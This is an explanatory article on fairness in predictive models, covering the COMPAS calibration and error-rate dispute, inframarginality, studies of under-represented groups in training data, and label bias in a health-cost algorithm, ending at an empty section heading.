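For example, if negatives have an average score of 0.2 in a group with 40% prevalence, positives must average 0.7. If negatives also average 0.2 in a group with 20% prevalence, positives must average 0.2 too, so the average score is the same for positives and negatives.

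The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, as Chouldechova confirmed, so with re-arrest rates this far apart its scores had to be unbalanced.

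Equal prevalence makes the three conditions compatible, but a useful score may still fail to meet them. Giving everybody a score equal to the prevalence meets all three, but doesn't help a judge distinguish who is more likely to be re-arrested.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because a court that applied the same standard to everyone would produce them too.

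Detaining a defendant has a cost, and it has a benefit if he would otherwise have committed a violent crime. Detention is worthwhile when the probability of such a crime exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. If society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. As long as costs and benefits are the same for all defendants, the best policy is to apply the same threshold to everyone.

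Suppose a tool assigns each defendant a risk of either 10% or 40%, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. The court detains those at 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained at 40% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Released at 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Prevalence | 250/1,000 = 25% | 160/1,000 = 16% |
| Precision | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 300/750 = 40% | 120/840 = 14% |
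| False negative rate | 50/250 = 20% | 80/160 = 50% |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County, yet no one faces a stricter standard because of their group. Whether a court applies equal standards depends on how it treats people at the margin, near the threshold. Error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below it. Economists call this problem inframarginality. A higher FPR may mean that a group faces a lower threshold, or only that more of its members are high-risk.

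Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that the best decisions almost never equalise error rates across groups, although risk distributions for which they coincidentally do are mathematically possible.

A high FPR need not mean that the tool has worse information about a group, either. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent re-arrest from the Broward County data, where the recorded rate was 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. The chance that the model ranked a re-arrested defendant above one with no such arrest was 76% among black defendants and 75% among white ones, although the FPR was much higher for the former. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse, by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. The FPR fell, and it matched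 that of white defendants when the ranking was right only 57% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Averaging had pulled most scores below the threshold. (With a threshold on the other side of the average, lost information can raise the FPR instead, as it did in the bank experiment on overlapping features.)

They also estimated the harm from equalising the FPR by using different thresholds. If 25% is the right threshold for everyone, the best pair would be about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but a lower threshold for black defendants would widen the gap, and the paper's subsequent argument depends on a higher one.) White defendants with a 20% risk would be jailed needlessly, while black defendants with a 30% risk would be released. If most victims of violence know their attacker, the additional crimes would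 mainly harm black communities.

Inframarginality also undermines Northpointe's defence, because precision is an average that includes people far from the threshold. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They found that a common test for discrimination, which compares the success rates of decisions between groups, can mislead in practice. They propose a test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together.

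Better evidence of unfair scoring is that people with the same score have different risks. This happens with women and men scored by COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended but more than 60% of the men did. A court that treats everyone with the same score alike will detain some women while releasing men who are more likely to reoffend. Leaving sex out of the score caused this problem, and Wisconsin avoids it by using separate tools for men and women.

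Passing this test doesn't prove a tool is fair, though. A bank could score loan applicants by postcode alone. If black and white people in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank refuses reliable black applicants in poorer areas loans that their incomes would justify.

The argument for a single threshold also has limits, some of which Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. Detaining a member of one group may do more social harm than detaining a member of another, which could justify different thresholds. And even if unequal error rates are weak evidence of discrimination, they measure a real burden. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk offenders longer sentences, and shows that among people who would not reoffend, the difference between groups in average sentence is proportional to the gap in FPR. If a high score added two years, the gap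 in ProPublica's table would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend served about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

### An accounting identity

The impossibility theorem rules out perfect fairness on all three conditions but leaves open how much unfairness of each kind must remain. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for the net total. For two groups, A and B, and an outcome that either happens or doesn't,

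miscalibration + imbalance = MSE · [P(Z = A | Y = 1) − P(Z = A | Y = 0)].

Here, miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of positives at the same score, summed over all scores. Imbalance is the difference between their average scores among people with the same outcome, summed over positives and negatives. Each difference is weighted by the share of all people who have that score or outcome, multiplied by group A's share of them and by group B's share. Differences therefore count most where both groups have many people.

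On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The bracket is group A's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal, which implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

The identity assumes that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, so that, for example, 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 are positive. It doesn't assume that scores are calibrated within each group.

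The two invented groups of defendants satisfy this assumption. Group A supplies 61% of the positives and 47% of the negatives, and the MSE is 0.1425, so the budget is about 0.0197. The risks are exactly right in both groups, so there is no miscalibration and the whole budget is imbalance. The court could eliminate the imbalance by giving everyone the same score, the overall prevalence of 20.5%. But the MSE would rise to 0.163 and the budget to 0.0225, and the whole budget would then be miscalibration, because the score would be too low for group A and too high for group B.

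Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on four datasets: the COMPAS data, grouped by race; US census records on income, grouped by sex; and German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records, both grouped by age. They trained four kinds of model with increasing numbers of features, leaving out the protected attribute, and adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall. In all four datasets, the measured total closely followed the prediction. This is reassuring about estimates from samples of ordinary size, but it doesn't test the theory, because the identity is true by algebra whenever its assumption holds.

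Their trials of existing fairness methods, which reweight training records, constrain training or adjust the outputs, are more informative. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the total. When the researchers penalised a logistic regression for imbalance, heavier penalties reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. On COMPAS, penalising imbalance only among re-arrested defendants increased the imbalance among the others until it changed sign.

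Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, since a more accurate score has a smaller budget. A more accurate score does have a smaller net total, but differences in opposite directions cancel in that total, so the score could still be more unfair on the measure that matters in a particular case. The link between accuracy and the budget is also weaker for outcomes with more than two values, such as income. For these outcomes, some imperfect scores can meet all the conditions even though the groups differ.

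The budget also depends on the recorded labels, so it is zero whenever wrong labels completely hide a prevalence gap, as in the earlier example of the investigators.

### Is a real difference a bias?

This arithmetic applies whether a prevalence gap is just or unjust. Researchers disagree about whether an accurately recorded gap should count as a bias in the data.

Data in which groups differ in prevalence is biased under Pombal and colleagues' definition, because the label depends on the group. Their definition requires no moral judgement and helps people anticipate that an imperfect model trained on such data is likely to have unequal error rates. The best objection is that it makes almost every dataset biased, including accurate ones, and that the word "bias" encourages people to correct accurate records. Pombal and colleagues could reply that dependence only makes unfairness possible,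 and that the outcome also depends on the model. That is reasonable, but the term "prevalence disparity" is less likely to be misunderstood.

Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree, calling it "misleading to characterize an algorithm or its training data as unfair" for accurately identifying existing patterns. They argue that if the risk estimates are right, altering them to equalise error rates only leads to worse decisions. In Broward County, however, it is hard to know whether the estimates are right, since an arrest is a faulty record of an offence, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that re-arrest rates only approximate reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if the data are accurate, which is that negatives in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This is a serious complaint, but more accurate labels would not answer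 it, because it is about judging people by statistics and what a court then does to them.

Others object because of how the gap arose. If discrimination in housing, schooling or work raised a group's crime rate, then decisions based on accurate records still reflect that discrimination, and people who suffered one injustice become more likely to suffer another. This argument relies on a moral premise and applies even if every label is correct.

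Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributed to the difference in re-arrest rates, but argue that changing a defendant's score does nothing about the causes, which policymakers can address directly. This argument is strongest where a decision depends on immediate danger, as in pretrial detention. It is weaker in lending, because loans affect who will be able to repay in future. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

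The choice between these views affects what an analyst should do with the training data. Equalising prevalence balanced the error rates in the bank experiment. It can also bring the data closer to the truth if the recorded gap comes from wrong labels. If the gap is real, equalising makes the data less accurate and has to be justified by what the resulting decisions would achieve for the people they affect.

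## Removing a group from the training data: under-representation

When researchers delete a group from the training data, predictions for its members often get only slightly worse. Under-representation, where a group has too few records of any kind, is still a more familiar explanation for unfair predictions than a difference in prevalence, and it has influenced both standards and law. The argument is plausible. It holds that models learn from examples, so a model with few examples of a group will predict badly for its members, and the remedy is to collect more.

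### Gender Shades

The best-known support for the argument is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they grouped by sex and by lighter or darker skin.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
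|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus precision, but its figures fit together only if they are the share of each group that the product got wrong.)

The errors followed the same pattern among South African members alone, whose pictures were of consistent quality. Poor photographs therefore do not explain the pattern, although the European pictures were generally sharper than the African ones.

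Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public collections of faces that researchers use as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. The companies may have trained their products on similarly skewed collections, but their documentation did not mention their training data. Because Buolamwini and Gebru audited finished products, they could not vary the training data to test whether under-representation caused the products to fail darker-skinned women.

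The results for Face++ also suggest that a general shortage of dark faces doesn't fully explain the errors. It misclassified a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men, so it evidently erred towards labelling dark faces male. This could result from a shortage of darker-skinned women in particular, or from reliance on signs of sex that work mainly for lighter-skinned people.

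### Two ways in which few records cause errors

One effect of under-representation is estimation error. If a model misses half of a group's fraud, and an auditor estimates this rate from n fraud cases, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/n). With 10 cases it is about 16 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 30% or 70%. With 1,000 cases it is 1.6 points. The same formula applies to proportions a model learns in training, such as the share of the group's fraudsters who use fake e-mail addresses. These errors can go in either direction, and they shrink as the number of records from the group grows, regardless of the group's share of the data.

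A model may also fit the majority's pattern. Suppose that among applicants with prepaid phones, 8% are fraudsters in group A and 2% in group B, and that the bank blocks anyone with a risk above 5%. If the model cannot tell the groups apart and 95% of these applicants belong to A, it estimates a risk of 7.7% and blocks them all, including the 98% of B's applicants who are honest. More records in the same proportions would not change this. If B supplied 60% of the applicants instead, the model would estimate a risk of 4.4% and block nobody, which would be better for B but would let through A's fraudsters.

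This second problem arises only where the groups' patterns differ, so it did not affect the coin-flip groups in the bank experiment.

Training a separate model for each group would avoid imposing the majority's pattern on other groups, but each model would have fewer records to learn from. In preliminary tests for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that separate models had higher error rates for both groups.

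### Noise, bias and variance

To tell such causes apart, Chen and colleagues imagine training a model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size, and divide a group's average error into three parts.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features.
- Bias is the error from a typical model's departure from that best predictor. The typical prediction for a person is the one that most of the trained models make.
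- Variance is the error from individual models' departures from the typical one, because each learned from a different sample.

"Bias" here describes the model, so it is a different sense from the two in the first section. Writing N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

When predictions are yes-or-no, a model that departs from a wrong typical prediction is right, so variance can reduce the error. The parts of the error are therefore net amounts.

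Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of a small group and 12% of a large one. Noise accounts for 10 points of the error in each group. Bias accounts for 6 points in the small group and 1 in the large one, and variance for 4 and 1. Collecting more records in the same proportions could remove the 3 points of the gap that come from variance. Removing the 5 points that come from bias would require a more flexible model or, if the model is following the majority's pattern, a larger share of records from the small group. If noise differed between the groups, none of these changes would remove the part of the gap it caused. The organisation would need features that are more informative about the group with the higher noise, unless it was willing to make predictions worse for the other group.

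Variance is easy to estimate by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot each group's error against the number of training records and extrapolate the curves to larger training sets.

They did this for a random forest that predicted from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. They estimated that with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a gap of 8 points in the false positive rate. The test added records for both sexes together, so it is evidence for collecting more data but not for changing the proportions of men and women. A smaller test on book reviews is evidence for changing the proportions, because adding reviews of books by the less represented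 sex might have eliminated the gap in error between male and female authors.

Some of the remaining gap in the census data probably came from the features. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Outside that group the rates were much closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men, and that finer job categories might help.

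Contrary to the usual argument, the best-represented group does not always get the most accurate predictions. In one study, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Black and Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate but had very different error rates, so prevalence does not explain the differences in error either.

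### Deleting the disadvantaged group

Ceccon and colleagues tested the argument more directly by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. They used seven datasets, one of them with two protected attributes, and tested every model on unaltered records. In separate runs, they kept the group but changed some or all of its positive labels to negative. A positive label generally marked either an outcome that benefits the person, such as good credit, or a disease that a doctor should find.

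The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, averaged over ten runs. The model is a neural network for image data and logistic regression for all other data.

| Prediction (disadvantaged group) | Unaltered | 80% deleted | All deleted | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
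| High income (unmarried people) | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending (black defendants) | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Low local crime (non-white communities) | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment (non-white people) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Good credit (aged 25 or under) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-ray (women) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
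| Skin tumour (dark skin) | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Gaps are in percentage points. Proxy strength is how well a classifier can identify the group from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Deleting a fifth of the group, or even four-fifths, changed no gap by more than three points. Deleting the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight settings, for women in the income data and women in the X-rays. The employment model identified 79% of employed non-white people when its training data included non-white people and 78% when it included none, so what it learned from white people evidently applied to non-white people too.

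The results for women in the income data suggest that a group's presence matters more than its share. The gap hardly changed until the last fifth of the women were removed. The dataset has more than 32,000 people, so an 80% cut would still have left more than a thousand women in training, enough for the model to learn most of what it needed. One possible reason for the jump at full deletion is that the data list married people as husbands or wives, so a model trained only on men cannot learn what being a wife predicts.

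Deleting all unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap between them and married people. The effect was clearest for random forests, where the share of high-earning unmarried people correctly identified rose from 35% to 51%. Only 7% of unmarried people in the data had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained on everyone can use proxies for marital status to predict a lower chance of high income for unmarried people, whereas a model trained only on married people cannot learn that difference. Deleting the group therefore also removed a prevalence disparity, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of having too few records.

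The result also depends on the measure. In the skin images, deletion did not significantly change the gap in true positive rates. But on balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, people with dark skin went from a one-point advantage to a disadvantage of three or four points at every level of deletion. Under-representation therefore did some harm, though Ceccon and colleagues are right that it did less than researchers generally assume.

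### Why wrong labels did more damage

Flipping all of the group's positive labels widened the gap in seven of the eight settings, usually by far more than deleting the group did. When a group is missing, the model applies what it learned from other people, which may be roughly right, whereas false labels teach it something wrong about the group. In the income data, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels changed only about 2% of the women's records but produced the same 21-point gap as deleting every woman.

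The exception for black defendants is misleading. When all of their positive labels were flipped, the share of non-reoffenders the model classified correctly fell from 68% to 7% among black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap between the groups changed little because the model became nearly useless for both. A support vector classifier predicted that everyone would reoffend, which reduced the gap to zero.

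Proxies largely explain why the damage spread to white defendants here but stayed within one group elsewhere. Flipping all the positives produced gaps of 48 to 67 points in the four settings with proxy strength above 0.9, and 9 to 28 points in the others. The mammogram experiment showed the same contrast between groups that a model can and cannot recognise. The flips also widened the gap less after Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from two of the datasets.

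*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an independent test on medical images. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of one group's positives as negative and compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any setting where the groups were hard to tell apart (a separability score below 0.9). Above that, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. In one set of X-rays divided by sex, accuracy also fell for the correctly labelled group. The researchers think the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer useful records for each. If so, wrong labels in one group effectively created a shortage of records in the other.

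Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a group with some wrong labels is better left out of the training data. They changed 20% of the group's positive labels to negative, then compared models trained with the whole group and with none of it. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The exception was unmarried people, for whom leaving the group out had helped even when the labels were correct. These results show that adding badly labelled records may not help a group, but they are too weak to justify excluding the group. Correcting the labels would be better, if possible.

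The records used to adjust a model also need correct labels. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled the largest group in their mammogram data, the true positive rate for that group was 90% with a threshold chosen using correct labels and 52% with one chosen using labels with the same errors.

### How far the result reaches

The deletion experiments treat the original labels as correct. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", but they mean only that they did not alter it. The labels for defendants record re-arrest, and software extracted the X-ray labels from doctors' written reports. If these labels are less accurate for one group, the gap measured on the test data may stay the same while the real gap changes.

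The deletions were also random, whereas a hospital that sees few women might see mainly those with severe disease. Another limitation is that the datasets are popular benchmarks in which many groups seem to share the majority's pattern.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". They recommend that when good records of a disadvantaged group are scarce, developers use them first to test a model and only then to train it. This is sensible because developers without such records cannot find out whether the majority's pattern applies to the group.

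### When a group's share matters

The effect of under-representation depends on the group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took trained neural networks and trained them further on new data, varying one group's share of that data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total number of records the same. For older patients in a set of chest X-rays, the share made no difference. For skin images from one of several sources, a model trained without any images from that source was almost 10% less accurate on them.

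They tested whether groups benefit from a larger share of the training data if they were scarce in the original data, if the original model served them badly, or if their labels were very unbalanced. None of these common explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit. A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that summarises each input before the final decision. They compared people with the same label, so this distance is a class-conditional difference, but in what the network had learned rather than in the raw features. This measure is closer to what matters than the formula in the bank study, because a network trained for one task can ignore differences that are irrelevant to it.

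In a simple example, a network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It could classify red digits after further training on green ones alone, because colour was irrelevant. But after further training only on digits on one side of five, it did much worse with digits on the other side, because digits such as 3 and 7 look different.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. The distance between two groups is the largest difference in the probability that their members' representations fall in any given region, so it runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. Suppose this distance is at most ε among people with the same label, and that two models differ only in the final layer, which each learned from a different mix of groups. Then a group's accuracy differs between the two models by at most

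2ε + the difference in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem does not imply that the mix matters when the distance is large, but in the experiments it tended to matter more at larger distances. This held even when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch, which made the effects up to ten times as large.

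The distances between groups' representations can help developers choose which records to collect. In two large models built for X-rays, representations differed more by image type than by age, ethnicity or sex. As expected from these distances, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. Distances estimated from small samples tend to be too large, so the method is least reliable for the smallest groups. A broad category such as "non-white" may also hide a smaller group whose share of the training data does affect accuracy.

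Skin-cancer images provide some evidence for the usual argument. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on seven mixes of men and women and tested them on equal numbers of both. They kept the numbers of benign and malignant images equal, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the results. An ordinary network did better for men when women made up 25%, 5% or none of the training images. It did about equally well for both sexes when the images were balanced, and even when men made up only 25% or 5% of them. It favoured women only when the training images included no men.

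The same study found a different pattern for age. Results were best for patients aged 50 or under whether the training data contained mostly younger people, mostly older people or equal numbers of each. Older patients' lesions may be harder to classify, in which case balancing the ages would not close the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the training set with mostly older patients was only half the size of the one with mostly younger patients. Raumanns and colleagues ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests, so small differences in either experiment could be due to chance.

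Studies that only compare existing groups are much harder to interpret. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that patients under 40 had the worst results in three X-ray datasets, and attributes this to their small share of the data (6% to 32%). But it measures performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. Precision falls when a disease is rarer, even if the model detects it equally well. If younger patients had less disease, that alone could explain their lower scores.

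*FairLLaVA* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that combine images and text. In one X-ray collection, white patients were the largest racial group but never had the best results, while black patients almost always did, despite being less than half as numerous. In another, patients over 65 were the largest age group but never had the best results. The largest group therefore doesn't always do best, but a smaller group might still benefit from extra records. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the group's share while holding the rest of the data fixed.

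### When the group and the outcome are both rare

A group may have plenty of records but very few positive ones. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, call data "doubly imbalanced" when both the group and the positive label are rare. They used the synthetic bank data that Jesus and colleagues published. Of 900,000 training records, 38,394 were for applicants aged 50 or over, and only 1,332 of those were fraudulent.

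Three of the four standard classifiers detected no fraud, yet were 99% accurate. Giving the two age groups equal shares of the training data did not help, since fraud was still only 1.1% of the records. Raising fraud to half of the records led the classifiers to flag it, whether or not the age groups also had equal shares.

The choice of threshold may explain why balancing the labels seemed to matter more than balancing the groups. The classifiers apparently used the usual threshold of 50%, and when fraud is this rare, few applications are more likely to be fraudulent than honest. Pombal and colleagues detected much of the fraud in a dataset where it was just as rare by choosing a threshold that flagged 5% of honest applicants. A bank should try a lower threshold before it discards most of its honest records to balance the labels.

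After balancing, the reported precision and accuracy were both about 76% for several classifiers. This is impossible at a true positive rate of 76% if only 1% of applicants are fraudsters, so the researchers must have tested these models on balanced records too. In a later test with the original proportions, their tuned random forests had a precision of only about 17% and caught about a fifth of the fraud.

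That later test also shows how estimation error can mislead an auditor. Yalcin and colleagues searched for the mix of groups and labels that gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Their fairness measure, a form of demographic parity, was the share of older applicants flagged divided by the share of younger ones flagged, and they accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. A perfect model would fail this test because fraud was about 3.5 times as common among the older applicants. To save time, they searched using a sample of 5,000 records, with 1,000 in each test. A test of that size would contain about 43 older applicants, of whom one or two would be fraudsters.

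| Ratio of older to younger applicants flagged | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Fair representation method | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The large test had about 100,000 records, and all five final models fell outside the acceptable range. Yalcin and colleagues consider the deterioration "expected and acceptable", but it means the search had mostly selected models that looked fair by chance. Each small test had so few older applicants that some of the many mixes the researchers tried were bound to give a ratio close to 1.

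The number of positives in a group determines how precisely an auditor can measure the group's FNR. Measuring a rate near 50% to within about 5 percentage points takes about 400 fraud cases from the group. At the older applicants' fraud rate of 3.5%, the auditor would need about 11,500 of their records for testing alone.

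## Health costs as a stand-in for illness: label noise

More records do not help a group if the labels measure the wrong thing. A well-known example is a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the tool ranked patients by their predicted cost, and that black patients cost less than equally ill white patients.

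### The care-management programme

High-risk care management programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The researchers obtained one tool's scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients of a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The features came from a year of insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical costs in the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

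At the 97th percentile of the risk score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts could depend on who gets to see a doctor, but blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern. At any given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

The tool was nevertheless roughly calibrated for costs. At the median score, black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. It therefore passes the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute when the outcome is cost, but not when it is illness.

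Health costs and illness differ as outcomes because black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias, whatever caused the difference.

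### What a better label changed

The paper's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of black patients among those who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which would not be available to any tool in advance, and it never gave a place to a sicker white patient from below the cutoff. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the bias but is a poor forecast of whom a better tool would select.

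In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
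| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of black patients nearly doubled between the first label and the last. An analyst who compared only the models' accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant, because each model was fairly good at finding the patients that the other labels would pick out.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments and did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the paper's test found no significant difference between the two figures. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

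The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the tool as Impact Pro and quotes the demand that the company show the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. The regulators reasoned that relying on past spending favours white patients because they have had better access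 to care, Star Tribune (2019) reported.

### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Some errors are random, like those of the bank clerk in the earlier example.

Other errors depend on the group. For example, doctors may diagnose a disease less reliably in women, so more of the women who have it are recorded as healthy.

The error in the care-management case was the choice of target. The programme was meant for people who were ill, but the label measured spending. The hospital's records of what each patient cost may have been accurate, and checking them for data-entry mistakes would not have revealed this error.

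Researchers use "label bias" in two senses. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines it as systematic error associated with a group, annotator, tool or protocol. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines it as the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target. The definitions overlap, since treating high cost as a sign of need will wrongly count more ill black patients than ill white patients as not needing help. But the remedies differ, because an organisation can correct mistaken diagnoses one by one, while bills that are already accurate have to be replaced with a different measure of need.

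### The flip model

Earlier work on fair classification with wrong labels mostly assumed the same error rates in every group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) instead gives each group z its own two error rates. Y is the true label and Ỹ is the recorded one.

- ε⁺ = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, Z = z) is the chance that a true positive becomes a recorded negative.
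- ε⁻ = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = z) is the chance that a true negative becomes a recorded positive.

If the group's true prevalence is p, its recorded prevalence is p(1 − ε⁺) + (1 − p)ε⁻, where ε⁺ is the share of true positives recorded as negative and ε⁻ is the share of true negatives recorded as positive. For example, if 400 of 1,000 people are truly positive, ε⁺ = 25% and ε⁻ = 0, the recorded prevalence is 30%.

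The same relation holds among people with the same features, as Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, show:

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, Z) = ε⁻ + (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻) · P(Y = 1 | X, Z).

The recorded probability rises in a straight line with the true probability as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. A model trained on the recorded labels can therefore still rank people correctly within a group. In the example, someone with a true probability of 60% appears to have a 45% probability. A threshold of 50% would wrongly exclude that person, but lowering the group's threshold to 37.5% would give the same decisions as applying 50% to the true probabilities.

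Rankings across groups are less reliable. The same person would rank below someone with a true probability of 50% from a group whose labels are correct.

In the model, errors depend only on the true label and the group. *GFLC* (2025), which presents a method for correcting labels, also considers errors that depend on a person's features. Errors in health costs are probably closer to this second type, because a patient who lives far from a specialist is likely to cost less than an equally ill patient who lives nearby. Such errors can also distort the ranking within a group, which no change of threshold can correct.

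### Why evaluation fails too

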